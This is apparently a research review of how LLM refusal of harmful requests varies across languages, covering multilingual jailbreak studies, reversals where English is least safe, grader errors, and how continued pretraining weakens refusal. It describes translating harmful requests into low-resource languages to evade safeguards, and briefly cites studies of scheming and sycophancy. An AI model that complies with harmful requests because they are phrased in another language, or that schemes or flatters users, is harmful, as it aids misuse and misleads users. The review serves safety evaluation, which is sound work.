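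A similar check in the low tier is hardly possible. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) puts Amharic and Yoruba each below 0.004% of a 2023 crawl, less than half of Khmer's share in 2026. Their average refusal rates (29.0% and 43.6%) are also lower than Khmer's. This fits the idea that the amount of text matters, but it compares only three languages across two different crawls.

Using each language's tier instead of its exact share of the pretraining data makes it possible to include all 23 languages. The correlation between tier and refusal rate is then 0.89, and it is still 0.73 without the six low-tier languages. So the low-tier languages account for most of the decline in refusal rates, but even among the rest, high-tier languages mostly have higher rates than medium-tier ones.

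But none of the medium-tier languages uses the Latin alphabet. The three high-tier languages in other scripts (Russian, Chinese and Japanese) have an average refusal rate of 83.4%, which is 4.5 points above the medium tier, compared with 9 points for the high tier as a whole. Half of the drop from the high to the medium tier could therefore be due to script, or something that goes with it, rather than the amount of text. The drop from the medium to the low tier is harder to explain by script, because Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet and their average of 46.4% is barely above the 42.6% of the other four low-tier languages.

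The Japanese and Korean figures may also be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini graded 57.0% of Llama's replies to harmful requests as refusals in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean. PolyGuard put both rates above 95%, while Qwen3Guard put them at 65.0% and 57.5%. Nobody checked these replies by hand, so it is unclear which grader is right. If PolyGuard is right, the average refusal rate varies little across the ten languages above Khmer in the table. It is 91% in Thai and between 94% and 97% in the other nine.

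### The same language in different models

Crawl share is a property of a language, so it cannot explain why two models behave differently in the same language. These differences are very large in the low tier, where Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic, Llama 9.8% and Gemma 72.7%. In Swahili the rates were 22.9%, 38.6% and 86.2%. Gemma refused slightly more often in Swahili than Qwen did in French, which has at least 46 times Swahili's share of the web.

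The low-resource languages with the weakest refusal differ from model to model. Yoruba has the highest harmful refusal rate of the six in Qwen (though with very high over-refusal) and the second-lowest in both Llama and Gemma. Burmese has the lowest rate in Gemma and ranks in the middle in Llama. The rank correlations between pairs of models across the six languages are −0.43, 0.09 and 0.37. If the amount of text on the web largely determined refusal among low-resource languages, the three rankings should be much more similar.

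This is stronger evidence against crawl share as a predictor than against pretraining text as a cause. Google may have trained Gemma on more Swahili and Amharic than Alibaba used for Qwen, in which case the amount of text could still explain the difference. Gemma may also have had better or broader safety training, and it is slightly larger than the other two models. Either way, a language's tier is a poor guide to how safe a particular model will be in that language, and developers can only find out by testing the model.

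### Whether the gap persists in newer models

For *LSR*, Faruna (2026) wrote 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the matching English requests, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna argues that the order of the four languages follows the amount of text each has online, from Yoruba with the most to Igala with the least.

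The sample is far too small to support that ordering. Each request accounts for 7 percentage points, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. Even the gap with English is doubtful, because the English requests were blunt while the others were framed as fiction, folklore or history, which could lower refusal in any language. The automatic grader also mainly looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would tend to count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The result is a good reason to run a larger test with matched wording, but it is weak evidence of how the amount of text affects refusal.

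*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), by contrast, found little variation in GPT-4o's unsafe response rates on plain harmful requests in ten languages, from 3.0% in German to 8.0% in Bengali. Telugu had the same rate as English (4.0%), and Swahili the same as Chinese and Arabic (5.5%). In 2023, both teams had measured about 13% for GPT-4 in Bengali. The request sets differ, so the drop to 8.0% proves little, but such similar rates across languages are hard to reconcile with a strong effect of the amount of text in this model.

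*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested models in seven languages as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools over several turns. Unlike in the earlier chat tests, switching away from English did not consistently increase harmful compliance. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of misbehavior, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. It reports that one Qwen3 model scored 34.2% higher on a scheming index in four other languages than in English and Chinese, but the researchers had to estimate how much of each language the model was trained on.

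Lemofouet and colleagues describe the gap as persistent after reviewing the literature. Their newer evidence includes a study of 12 Indic languages, in which safety was consistently lower in languages with fewer resources. But they also rely on the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which cannot show that the gap has persisted. There is solid evidence that small open models from 2024 have a large gap. For plain requests to a bigger commercial model, the gap may be only a few points, at least in languages as widely spoken as Bengali and Swahili. The ten languages in the GPT-4o test do not include languages such as Zulu and Hmong, where GPT-4 did worst.

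There is little public evidence either way for the strongest recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says that output quality varies by language. Its summary reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but does not break this result down by language. The card's section on multilingual performance covers two capability tests.

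An overall refusal rate can hide a gap as large as the one Aziz and colleagues measured. Suppose a developer runs 95% of its tests in English, where the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and 5% in low-resource languages, where it refuses 44%. The overall rate would be 96%.

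## Models and languages that break the pattern

Some models give harmful answers most often in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this in 22 of the 61 model configurations tested, including every version of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek. English almost certainly had more pretraining text than any other language in the test, so the amount of text cannot alone determine how often a model refuses.

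The researchers tested 16 closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at four sampling settings, which control how random the wording of a reply is, and counted each setting as a configuration. They sent each configuration the 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded them.

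### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high unsafe response rate in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe in general, that the requests are hard to recognize as harmful, or that something goes wrong in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together:

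chance of a safe reply = S(sharpness × (safety − difficulty))

safety = the model's general safety + the model's adjustment for the language

difficulty = the request's difficulty in English + the language's overall difficulty + the request's own gap in that language

S is the logistic curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%. A model's general safety reflects how it handles all the requests, with English as the baseline. Its adjustment for Swahili is positive if it does better in Swahili than its general safety would suggest. A request is difficult if even fairly safe models answer it harmfully. A language's overall difficulty applies to every model and every request in that language. The last term, the request's own gap, covers whatever the other terms don't explain, such as a question that models answer far more often in Bengali than those terms would predict. Sharpness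 measures how well a request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

A model with a general safety of 2 has an 88% chance of replying safely in English to a request with a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 1. If Swahili has an overall difficulty of 0.5, the chance of a safe reply in Swahili falls to 82%. If this request also has a gap of 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to 62%.

Many combinations of these numbers would fit the same replies equally well. For example, the fit stays the same if Swahili's overall difficulty rises and every request's Swahili gap falls by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore set all the language terms to zero for English, used 40 requests that behave similarly across languages as fixed points, and kept the other gaps close to zero unless the data clearly supported larger ones. The choice of English as the baseline matters little. When each of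 the other nine languages was used instead, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

None of these terms measures text, so a language that comes out as difficult is not necessarily one with little pretraining text.

The gaps follow resource level only loosely. In Javanese, 44% of the requests (not counting the 40 fixed points) had a gap larger than the language's overall offset, as did 34% in Swahili. The other seven languages ranged from 17% to 27%. Bengali falls in that range with Italian and Chinese, although Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, like Swahili and Javanese. Language and type of harm together account for only 8% of the variation in the gaps, so most of the variation is specific to particular requests in particular languages.

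Models also replied less consistently in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. A model more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on the next, so single-attempt tests are noisier in these languages.

### Where English is the least safe language

The reversal appeared in 22 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models showed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each. When each model is counted once, six of 16 show the reversal.

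Grok's unsafe response rate was much higher in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% for the versions that answer without reasoning first, and 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. DeepSeek's rate averaged only about 3% over the ten languages, so its reversal is probably a few percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another set of translated requests, which shares only four of its ten languages with MultiJail. They left out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors. English was the least safe language for 22 of the remaining 53 configurations, the same number as in the first test. The match is partly a coincidence, because eight Grok configurations no longer showed this reversal and eight GPT configurations now did. The second test supports the claim that reversals happen, but not that they belong to particular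 model families.

A reversal is also weak evidence about transfer. Grok's non-reasoning versions had by far the lowest general safety in the study (an average of −0.36, against 0.92 for all configurations). If a model's safety fine-tuning is weak in English, it has little refusal to transfer, and the order of the languages can depend on other differences between them. Only xAI could measure how well refusal transferred from English to Bengali, because nobody else can test Grok without its safety fine-tuning.

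### Could the reversal be a measurement error?

Failure to understand Bengali does not seem to explain why Grok looks safer in that language. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension. It flagged 2.2% of replies across the three low-resource languages, and removing them hardly changed the results.

| Language | Grok's unsafe response rate | Incomprehension responses | Unsafe response rate without them |
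|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension would have to affect about 30% of the Javanese replies and 44% of the Bengali ones to explain the whole difference from English. The audit was lenient, because it accepted any reply that engaged with the content, even one that misread the request, but it seems unlikely to have missed that many misunderstandings.

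Translation errors are a real problem in MultiJail, but correcting them would tend to widen Grok's reversal. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with some problems, which is surprising because the dataset was reportedly translated by native speakers. Six severe mistranslations were among the requests with the largest gaps. The Bengali version of a question about stealing a car is about warming one up, and another Bengali request mentions medicine where the English has illegal drugs. Models answered such requests more readily, which made Bengali look less safe than it is. Over the whole dataset, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in the gaps.

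The requests may also suit English better because people wrote them in English. Some mention American institutions such as the FBI, and native speakers found that others sound less threatening even in perfect translation. Zhang and colleagues reply that every model received the same requests, yet only some models reversed. This is a good argument against wording as the whole explanation, but wording and a model's strictness could still act together. A permissive model could answer natural English requests more fully, while a strict model refuses either way. XSafety cannot settle the question because its requests were also first written in English. Requests written first in Bengali or Swahili and then translated into English would be a better test.

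The last possible explanation is grading error. Two of the researchers checked 300 replies, with help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and from Google Translate in most of the other languages. They agreed with the grader, GPT-5.2, on whether a reply was safe in 93.2% and 96.6% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.80 and 0.83). Agreement was lower in some languages than in English, but 30 replies per language are too few to conclude much from these differences. On a sample of 9,450 replies, GPT-5.2 and two other AI graders reached a kappa of 0.75 overall, ranging from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. Under one of the other graders, the rate of the least safe Grok configuration rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. Errors of this size could change the order of languages with similar rates, but they are unlikely to create a ten-point difference between English and Bengali, especially since the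 researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the reversing models and found the labels correct.

### Other tests of Grok and DeepSeek

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. GPT-4.1 classified each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or neither, and "neither" mostly means that the tested model had not understood the request. Grok-4 gave harmful answers to 23.1% of the requests in English and 9.0% in the African languages. For the newer Grok-4.3, the rates were 17.9% and 11.6%. Grok-4 also refused more often in the African languages (78.7% against 72.1%), so incomprehension cannot fully explain its lower rate of harmful answers there. DeepSeek-3.2 followed the usual pattern, giving harmful answers to 11.4% of the requests in English and 18.5% in the African languages.

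The Grok-4 result is less certain than it looks. Native speakers relabeled Grok-4's replies to 50 requests in six of the languages and counted 52.7% refusals and 20.0% harmful answers. These requests may have been harder than the rest, but GPT-4.1's labels also matched the human labels on only 71% of these replies. If the human figures are closer to the truth for the full set, the difference from English nearly disappears, though nobody relabeled the English replies.

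In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that English had the lowest unsafe response rate in all seven models, including Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, when they sent each request on its own. They used the 47 MultiJail requests with the best machine translations into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. DeepSeek's rate was highest in Zulu, at 17.4%. The sample is small, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model, though language clearly affected how often the models gave irrelevant replies. In machine-translated conversations over several turns, English instead had the highest average unsafe response rate, at 72.7%, compared with 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa. However, these conversations came from attacks that had already succeeded in English,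 and the Zulu and Xhosa versions drew more irrelevant replies.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives partial evidence that DeepSeek breaks the pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfectly safe, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 across four languages including English, while Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both, so neither showed a gap.

Rankings of languages by unsafe response rate are fragile when a model rarely fails, as with Claude Sonnet 4. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reports that the model's unsafe response rate on 200 plain requests was 6.0% in English and 1.5% in Bengali, a difference of nine requests. On a second set of 520 requests, the order reversed, with rates of 0.4% in English and 0.8% in Bengali.

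Based on these tests, a reversal is likely for some recent Grok models and doubtful for DeepSeek. The tests used different models, requests and languages, so their disagreements are not outright contradictions.

### When Chinese gets the fewest refusals

A very different kind of request also breaks the pattern. For *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has decided to give in and asks for help with a letter that apologizes for resisting and accepts all the blame. The researchers count an outright refusal to write the letter as the protective response. They wrote eight versions of the message, varying the boyfriend's stated reasons and his distress, and sent them to seven models in nine languages. Each model answered each version seven times in each language, for 3,528 replies.

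| Language | Refusals, all seven models | Refusals, without GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83% | 76% |
| English | 79% | 70% |
| Catalan | 72% | 61% |
| Russian | 68% | 55% |
| French | 66% | 52% |
| Arabic | 64% | 50% |
| Spanish | 62% | 47% |
| Hindi | 54% | 36% |
| Chinese | 43% | 20% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every language, so the differences come from the other five models. Chinese has more than seven times Arabic's share of the web but came last. Catalan did better than Spanish, which is spoken in the same region and is two classes higher on Joshi and colleagues' scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Chinese and Hindi differ reliably from English, so Hebrew's first place may be due to chance.

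The two models from Chinese developers contributed most to the low refusal rate in Chinese. DeepSeek refused in 84% of cases in English and 2% (one reply in 56) in Chinese. Qwen refused in 96% of cases in English and 25% in Chinese. The model from Mistral, a French company, refused least in Spanish and French. These models were surely trained on plenty of Chinese or French text, and the five models together described the tracking as a form of control about as often in Chinese as in English. They evidently recognized the situation and wrote the letter anyway. Chang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have done less safety tuning in their own languages than American companies do in English, but they can't confirm this from their data.

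DeepSeek did worst in English in the study by Zhang and colleagues and worst in Chinese here, though the two studies used different DeepSeek models. Even so, the results suggest that any claim about a model's least safe language should specify what kind of safety was tested.

The test uses only one scenario, a request for help with an apology letter. This request is not harmful on its face, and a developer's refusal training may contain nothing like it. The test probably measures a model's judgment about an unusual personal situation more than the trained refusal that most safety tests measure. A model that does poorly on this letter in Chinese may still do well on requests for help with fraud. The grading seems sound, since native speakers with experience in gender-based violence coded about 15% of the replies and agreed closely with the AI coders.

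Chang and colleagues' choice of languages also limits how far their result generalizes. Catalan and Hebrew have less text online than Spanish and Arabic, but far more than Yoruba or Lao. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a language with very little text might still follow the expected pattern. Their result is compatible with that of Aziz and colleagues, who found that refusal rates fell steeply mainly in such languages, including Amharic and Khmer.

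### Do the smallest languages only look safe?

Suppose a model understands harmful requests and refuses them in the languages with the most pretraining text. In languages with less text, it still understands them but refuses less often. In languages with the least, it cannot understand the requests, so it refuses little but also produces little that is harmful. The unsafe response rate would then be highest in the middle group, and apparent safety plotted against the amount of text would form a U.

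*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that replies in low-resource languages are more often harmful and more often irrelevant. The first tendency raises the unsafe response rate and the second lowers it, and which effect is larger could depend on how little text a language has.

A proper test needs at least three kinds of language, and it must count replies that show the model didn't understand the request separately from refusals. The human labels from Akinode and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements. Three native speakers per language sorted five models' replies to the same 50 requests. The table lists the languages by the share of replies that were neither harmful nor refusals.

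| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither | Harmful, leaving out "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 59% |

Harmful answers peak in Hausa, then fall steadily as more replies fail to address the request. The fall mostly disappears in the last column, which excludes those replies. Igbo and Amharic look safer than Swahili only because the models so often failed to address the request.

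This is what the hypothesis predicts, except that the languages are not in order of resources. Akinode and colleagues rank Swahili highest in resources, followed by Hausa and Amharic at a similar level, then Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. The average harmful rates for those three groups are 29%, 35% and 33%, so there is hardly a peak in the middle. The unsafe response rate in this sample rises and falls with how well the models understand a language, which depends only partly on the amount of text. The sample also can't establish the shape of a curve, because it has only 250 replies per language and no human labels for English.

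*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two sets of requests. On one set, the model with 14 billion weights gave harmful answers less often than the one with 7 billion in Bengali (15.5% against 44.5%) and Telugu (35.5% against 47.5%), but more often in Swahili (39.5% against 17.0%). The differences ran in the same directions on the second set. Plausibly, the smaller model often failed to understand the Swahili requests, while the larger one understood them well enough to comply. The study reports only harmful answers, so readers can't check how many of the smaller model's other replies were garbled.

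The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model also fits the hypothesis. Neuwinger and colleagues measured unsafe response rates of 3.0% in Chinese, 25.1% in Bengali, 25.8% in Albanian and 7.8% in Amharic. But the rate in Armenian was also low, at 9.3%. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed below 1% in all five languages, and a peak can appear only if a model gives a fair number of harmful answers.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, asked native speakers to score comprehension and harm separately in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Some of the six models refused almost nothing in Yoruba. Aya 101, trained on 101 languages, gave harmful answers to 60% of the English requests, but its responses showed comprehension of only 28% of the Yoruba ones, which kept its rate of harmful answers in Yoruba down. GPT-4o Mini, by contrast,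 had an unsafe response rate 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Whether Yoruba lies past the peak therefore depends on the model.

Models that also read images show similar signs. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes low-resource languages in which models give few harmful answers but also rarely refuse, and calls this "robustness-by-failure". *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) suggests the same explanation for a low rate of harmful answers in Norwegian, but this is only a guess, and an odd one given how much Norwegian text exists.

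The way a study scores garbled replies can create or hide the peak. *Minionese* (2026) counts every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, while other studies count only harmful answers. On the human labels in the table above, Amharic has the lowest unsafe response rate of the six languages if only harmful answers count (21.6%) and the highest if every non-refusal counts (84.8%). The problem is worse when the grader is less accurate in the language. GPT-4.1 chose the same label as the native speakers for 80% of the Swahili replies but only 57% of the Amharic ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such graders, cites one result where their consistency across languages averaged a kappa of only about 0.3.

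Tests that measure only refusal can't show whether there is a U-shape, because refusal should keep falling whether or not the model understands the prompt. The drop in refusal that Faruna reported from Yoruba to Igala is therefore compatible with one.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of garbled replies by using prepared ones. It presented six models with opinions in 38 languages, each with one reply that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines, and checked which reply the model assigned the higher probability. The results show no U-shaped pattern. All six models favored agreement most in the lowest-resource languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, by 11 to 36 percentage points more than in high-resource languages. However, the test measures agreement with a user rather than willingness to answer harmful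 requests, and it can mistake incomprehension for agreement, just as other tests can mistake it for safety, because a model that understands nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time. Guessing can't explain all of the results, since several models agreed on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time.

In larger models, the unsafe response rate may not fall again as pretraining data shrinks, at least in the languages that researchers usually test. In Nawal and colleagues' web-page experiment, the rate for four commercial models rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, then dipped to 60.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The models also fetched pages for many more harmful requests in the smaller languages, so the dip may reflect a different mix of requests. Among requests for which a model had fetched the page in English, the rate was 45.2% in English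 and ranged from 66.0% to 83.9% in the six other languages.

There is little evidence for a U-shape. Some models clearly look safer than they are in some languages because they don't understand the prompts, but no study has shown unsafe behavior rising and then falling as pretraining text increases over a wide, well-measured range.

If the peak exists, a model that learns a small language better could become more dangerous in it before it becomes safer. Akinode and colleagues saw this once, in Amharic. On requests written for African settings, the share of replies that were neither harmful nor refusals fell from 50% in Grok-3 to 27% in Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Both shares fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

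## What happens when text in a language is added to pretraining

Languages differ in many ways besides their amount of text, so a more direct test is to change a model's training text and measure its safety again. Several studies have done something close to this, though most were designed to improve translation or chat ability and measured safety as a secondary outcome.

### Where the bottleneck claim comes from

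The claim that pretraining is the bottleneck comes largely from *The Language Barrier*, which tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers machine-translated one set of safety examples so that each of ten languages had the same number. Five of the languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). They fine-tuned the base model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model. They also tested Meta's own chat version.

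GPT-4 sorted the replies to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies. The rates below leave out the irrelevant replies, so they are higher than unsafe response rates would be.

| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
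| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

(The paper lists each high-resource improvement as 3 points larger than this, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.)

The base model was about equally unsafe in both groups, so the gap opened during safety training, even though every language had the same number of safety examples. Fine-tuning on examples in a single low-resource language did not help, even in low-resource languages. The researchers conclude that the model could not learn much from safety examples in languages it had barely learned, and they attribute this to a lack of pretraining text.

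One mechanism is the reward model's poor accuracy in low-resource languages. Given two answers, it picked the better one 49.4% of the time in those languages, no better than chance, and 63.3% of the time in high-resource ones. Reinforcement learning in Hausa or Kamba therefore trained the model on scores that carried almost no information about safety. But 63.3% is also poor, and reinforcement learning made the model less safe than supervised fine-tuning alone in both groups of languages.

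This argument by elimination leaves other explanations open. The examples were equal in number, but a translation system probably produced worse Kamba than Spanish, so the model may have learned less from the Kamba examples because they were poorly translated. The tokenizer could also have made the examples in low-resource languages harder to learn from.

The near-equal starting point is also less solid than it looks. The base model gave a relevant reply to only 33.0% of requests in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones, so its rates describe a minority of replies. Multiplying the averages gives approximate shares of all replies:

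| Version | Group | Refused | Harmful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | High-resource | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| Base model | Low-resource | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta's chat version | High-resource | 58% | 32% | 9% |
| Meta's chat version | Low-resource | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Meta's training produced many more refusals in the high-resource languages but only a few more in the low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the model failed mainly by giving irrelevant responses, which fits the idea that it had been trained on too little text to understand the requests. With more text, it might understand them and still comply.

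### The comparison with ALMA

To test this directly, the same researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that another team had pretrained further to improve its translation.

| Model after the same fine-tuning | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| ALMA | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

ALMA was 2.4 points safer in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not narrow. The researchers take the low-resource improvement as evidence that more low-resource text in pretraining helps.

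The larger problem is that none of ALMA's extra text was in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu or Mongolian. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes up to 20 billion added tokens: 22% Russian, 20% German, 19% Chinese, 17% English, 14% Czech and 8% Icelandic.

The safety test in *The Language Barrier* used a checkpoint called ALMA-7B-Pretrain, which appears to predate ALMA's training on Flores-200, a collection of human translations in many languages. Xu and colleagues included Flores-200 only in the second training stage, which used 58,000 examples to teach the model to translate. *The Language Barrier* nevertheless describes ALMA as trained on low-resource text because its training data included Flores-200.

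Chinese and English were therefore the only tested languages with added text. If added text mainly helps the language it is written in, refusal should have improved more in Chinese than in Spanish, Portuguese or French. The published comparison gives only group averages, so readers can't check this. It also gives no rates for ALMA before the fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate a transfer ratio or how much the fine-tuning changed ALMA's behavior.

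A difference of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. Even if the researchers used all 520 AdvBench requests in each language, the low-resource rates would be based on only about 750 relevant replies per model, and the standard error of the difference would also be about 2.4 points. Harmful answers in the low-resource languages made up nearly the same share of all replies for Llama 2 (19.9%) and ALMA (20.3%).

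The one comparison that seemed to test the claim directly did not add the relevant text. It is weak evidence that adding text in six mostly European languages does little harm to safety in other languages, but it doesn't show how more Hausa text would affect refusal in Hausa.

### More Hausa and Swahili, but no refusal training

Models with the right kind of added text exist. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several open models on about 26 billion tokens, most of them in 20 African languages. They capped the largest languages and repeated text in the smaller ones, so that Hausa, Swahili and Amharic each contributed about 1.07 billion tokens. They did not include Twi, a Ghanaian language.

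Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers read the replies of one of these models, AfriqueQwen-8B, in English and four African languages. The model understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well. In Twi it often copied the request, repeated itself or invented Bible verses. These differences are roughly what one would expect from the amount of training text in each language, but the model also understood Amharic poorly, even though Amharic had as many training tokens as Hausa. The readers found the output in Amharic, which has its own script, unstable and broken.

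The model also complied with harmful requests in English, as base models usually do. It probably had little ability to refuse even before it was trained on the African text, so its English replies are weak evidence that this training weakened refusal. Yu and colleagues started from base models and released the results without instruction tuning, and Oppong and colleagues note in their appendix that AfriqueQwen has no safety tuning.

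More Hausa text cannot by itself teach a model to refuse. To test whether it helps refusal transfer, researchers could give AfriqueQwen and the original Qwen model the same safety fine-tuning, then compare their refusals in Hausa.

### Can more text weaken refusal?

Continued pretraining poses a different risk when it starts from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. The model can lose what it learned in safety fine-tuning, because nothing in the new training preserves it. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting.

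Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then ran ToxiGen, a hate-speech test, in English and in Chinese translation. The share of toxic output barely changed in English, from 0.03% to 0.05%. In Chinese it rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, still far below the base model's 24.80%.

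This may have happened because the extra training led the model to reply in Chinese. The original chat model answered Li and Lee's Chinese prompts in English 99% of the time. After the extra training, it answered in Chinese 83.5% of the time. Li and Lee also tried gentler methods that froze parts of the model or trained only small add-on modules (LoRA and (IA)³), and toxicity in Chinese rose almost in step with the share of Chinese replies. Forgetting is another possible explanation, but it would be odd for the model to forget only in Chinese, the language of the extra training.

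| Version of the chat model | Replies in Chinese | Toxic output in Chinese | Toxic output in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95% | 0.22% | 0.03% |
| (IA)³ module | 1.10% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| LoRA module | 28.85% | 0.79% | 0.03% |
| Attention layers frozen | 58.50% | 3.15% | 0.04% |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76.25% | 4.69% | 0.01% |
| All weights trained | 83.50% | 5.74% | 0.05% |
| First ten layers frozen | 89.20% | 7.12% | 0.08% |
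| LoRA module, faster training | 90.85% | 7.97% | 0.07% |

Across all twelve versions, the rank correlation between the table's first two columns is 0.95. Perhaps the chat model had learned to write safely in English but not in Chinese, and the extra text exposed a weakness that was already there by leading the model to answer in Chinese more often. The methods that produced more Chinese also changed the model more overall, so forgetting may be the cause instead. However, general forgetting should have raised toxicity in English too, and it stayed below 0.1% there in every version.

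The distinction hardly matters to a Chinese-speaking user, since the model became more useful and less safe in Chinese either way. It matters more to a developer, who would need to protect the old training if the model forgot, or add safety examples in Chinese if it never learned.

### Does the order of training matter?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, worked with the same language and a larger Llama 2, with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and, in some versions, on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers. They also tried to restore chat behavior without further training. They subtracted the original base model's weights from the chat model's weights to isolate the changes from Meta's chat training, then added this difference, which they call the chat vector, to the weights of the Chinese-trained base model.

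They tested each version on 200 requests in each of seven categories, including insults, crime and privacy, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the average over the categories.

| Order of training | Unsafe response rate | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chat model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 6.1% | 62.6% |
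| Base model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions, chat vector | 3.4% | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in the starting model, so the gap between them shows that a good part of Meta's safety training survived 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese and the instruction training that followed. The gap was largest for insults, where the unsafe response rate was 66.0% when training started from the base model and 13.0% when it started from the chat model. Huang and colleagues did not include the unmodified chat model in this test, so it is unknown how much of the safety training was lost.

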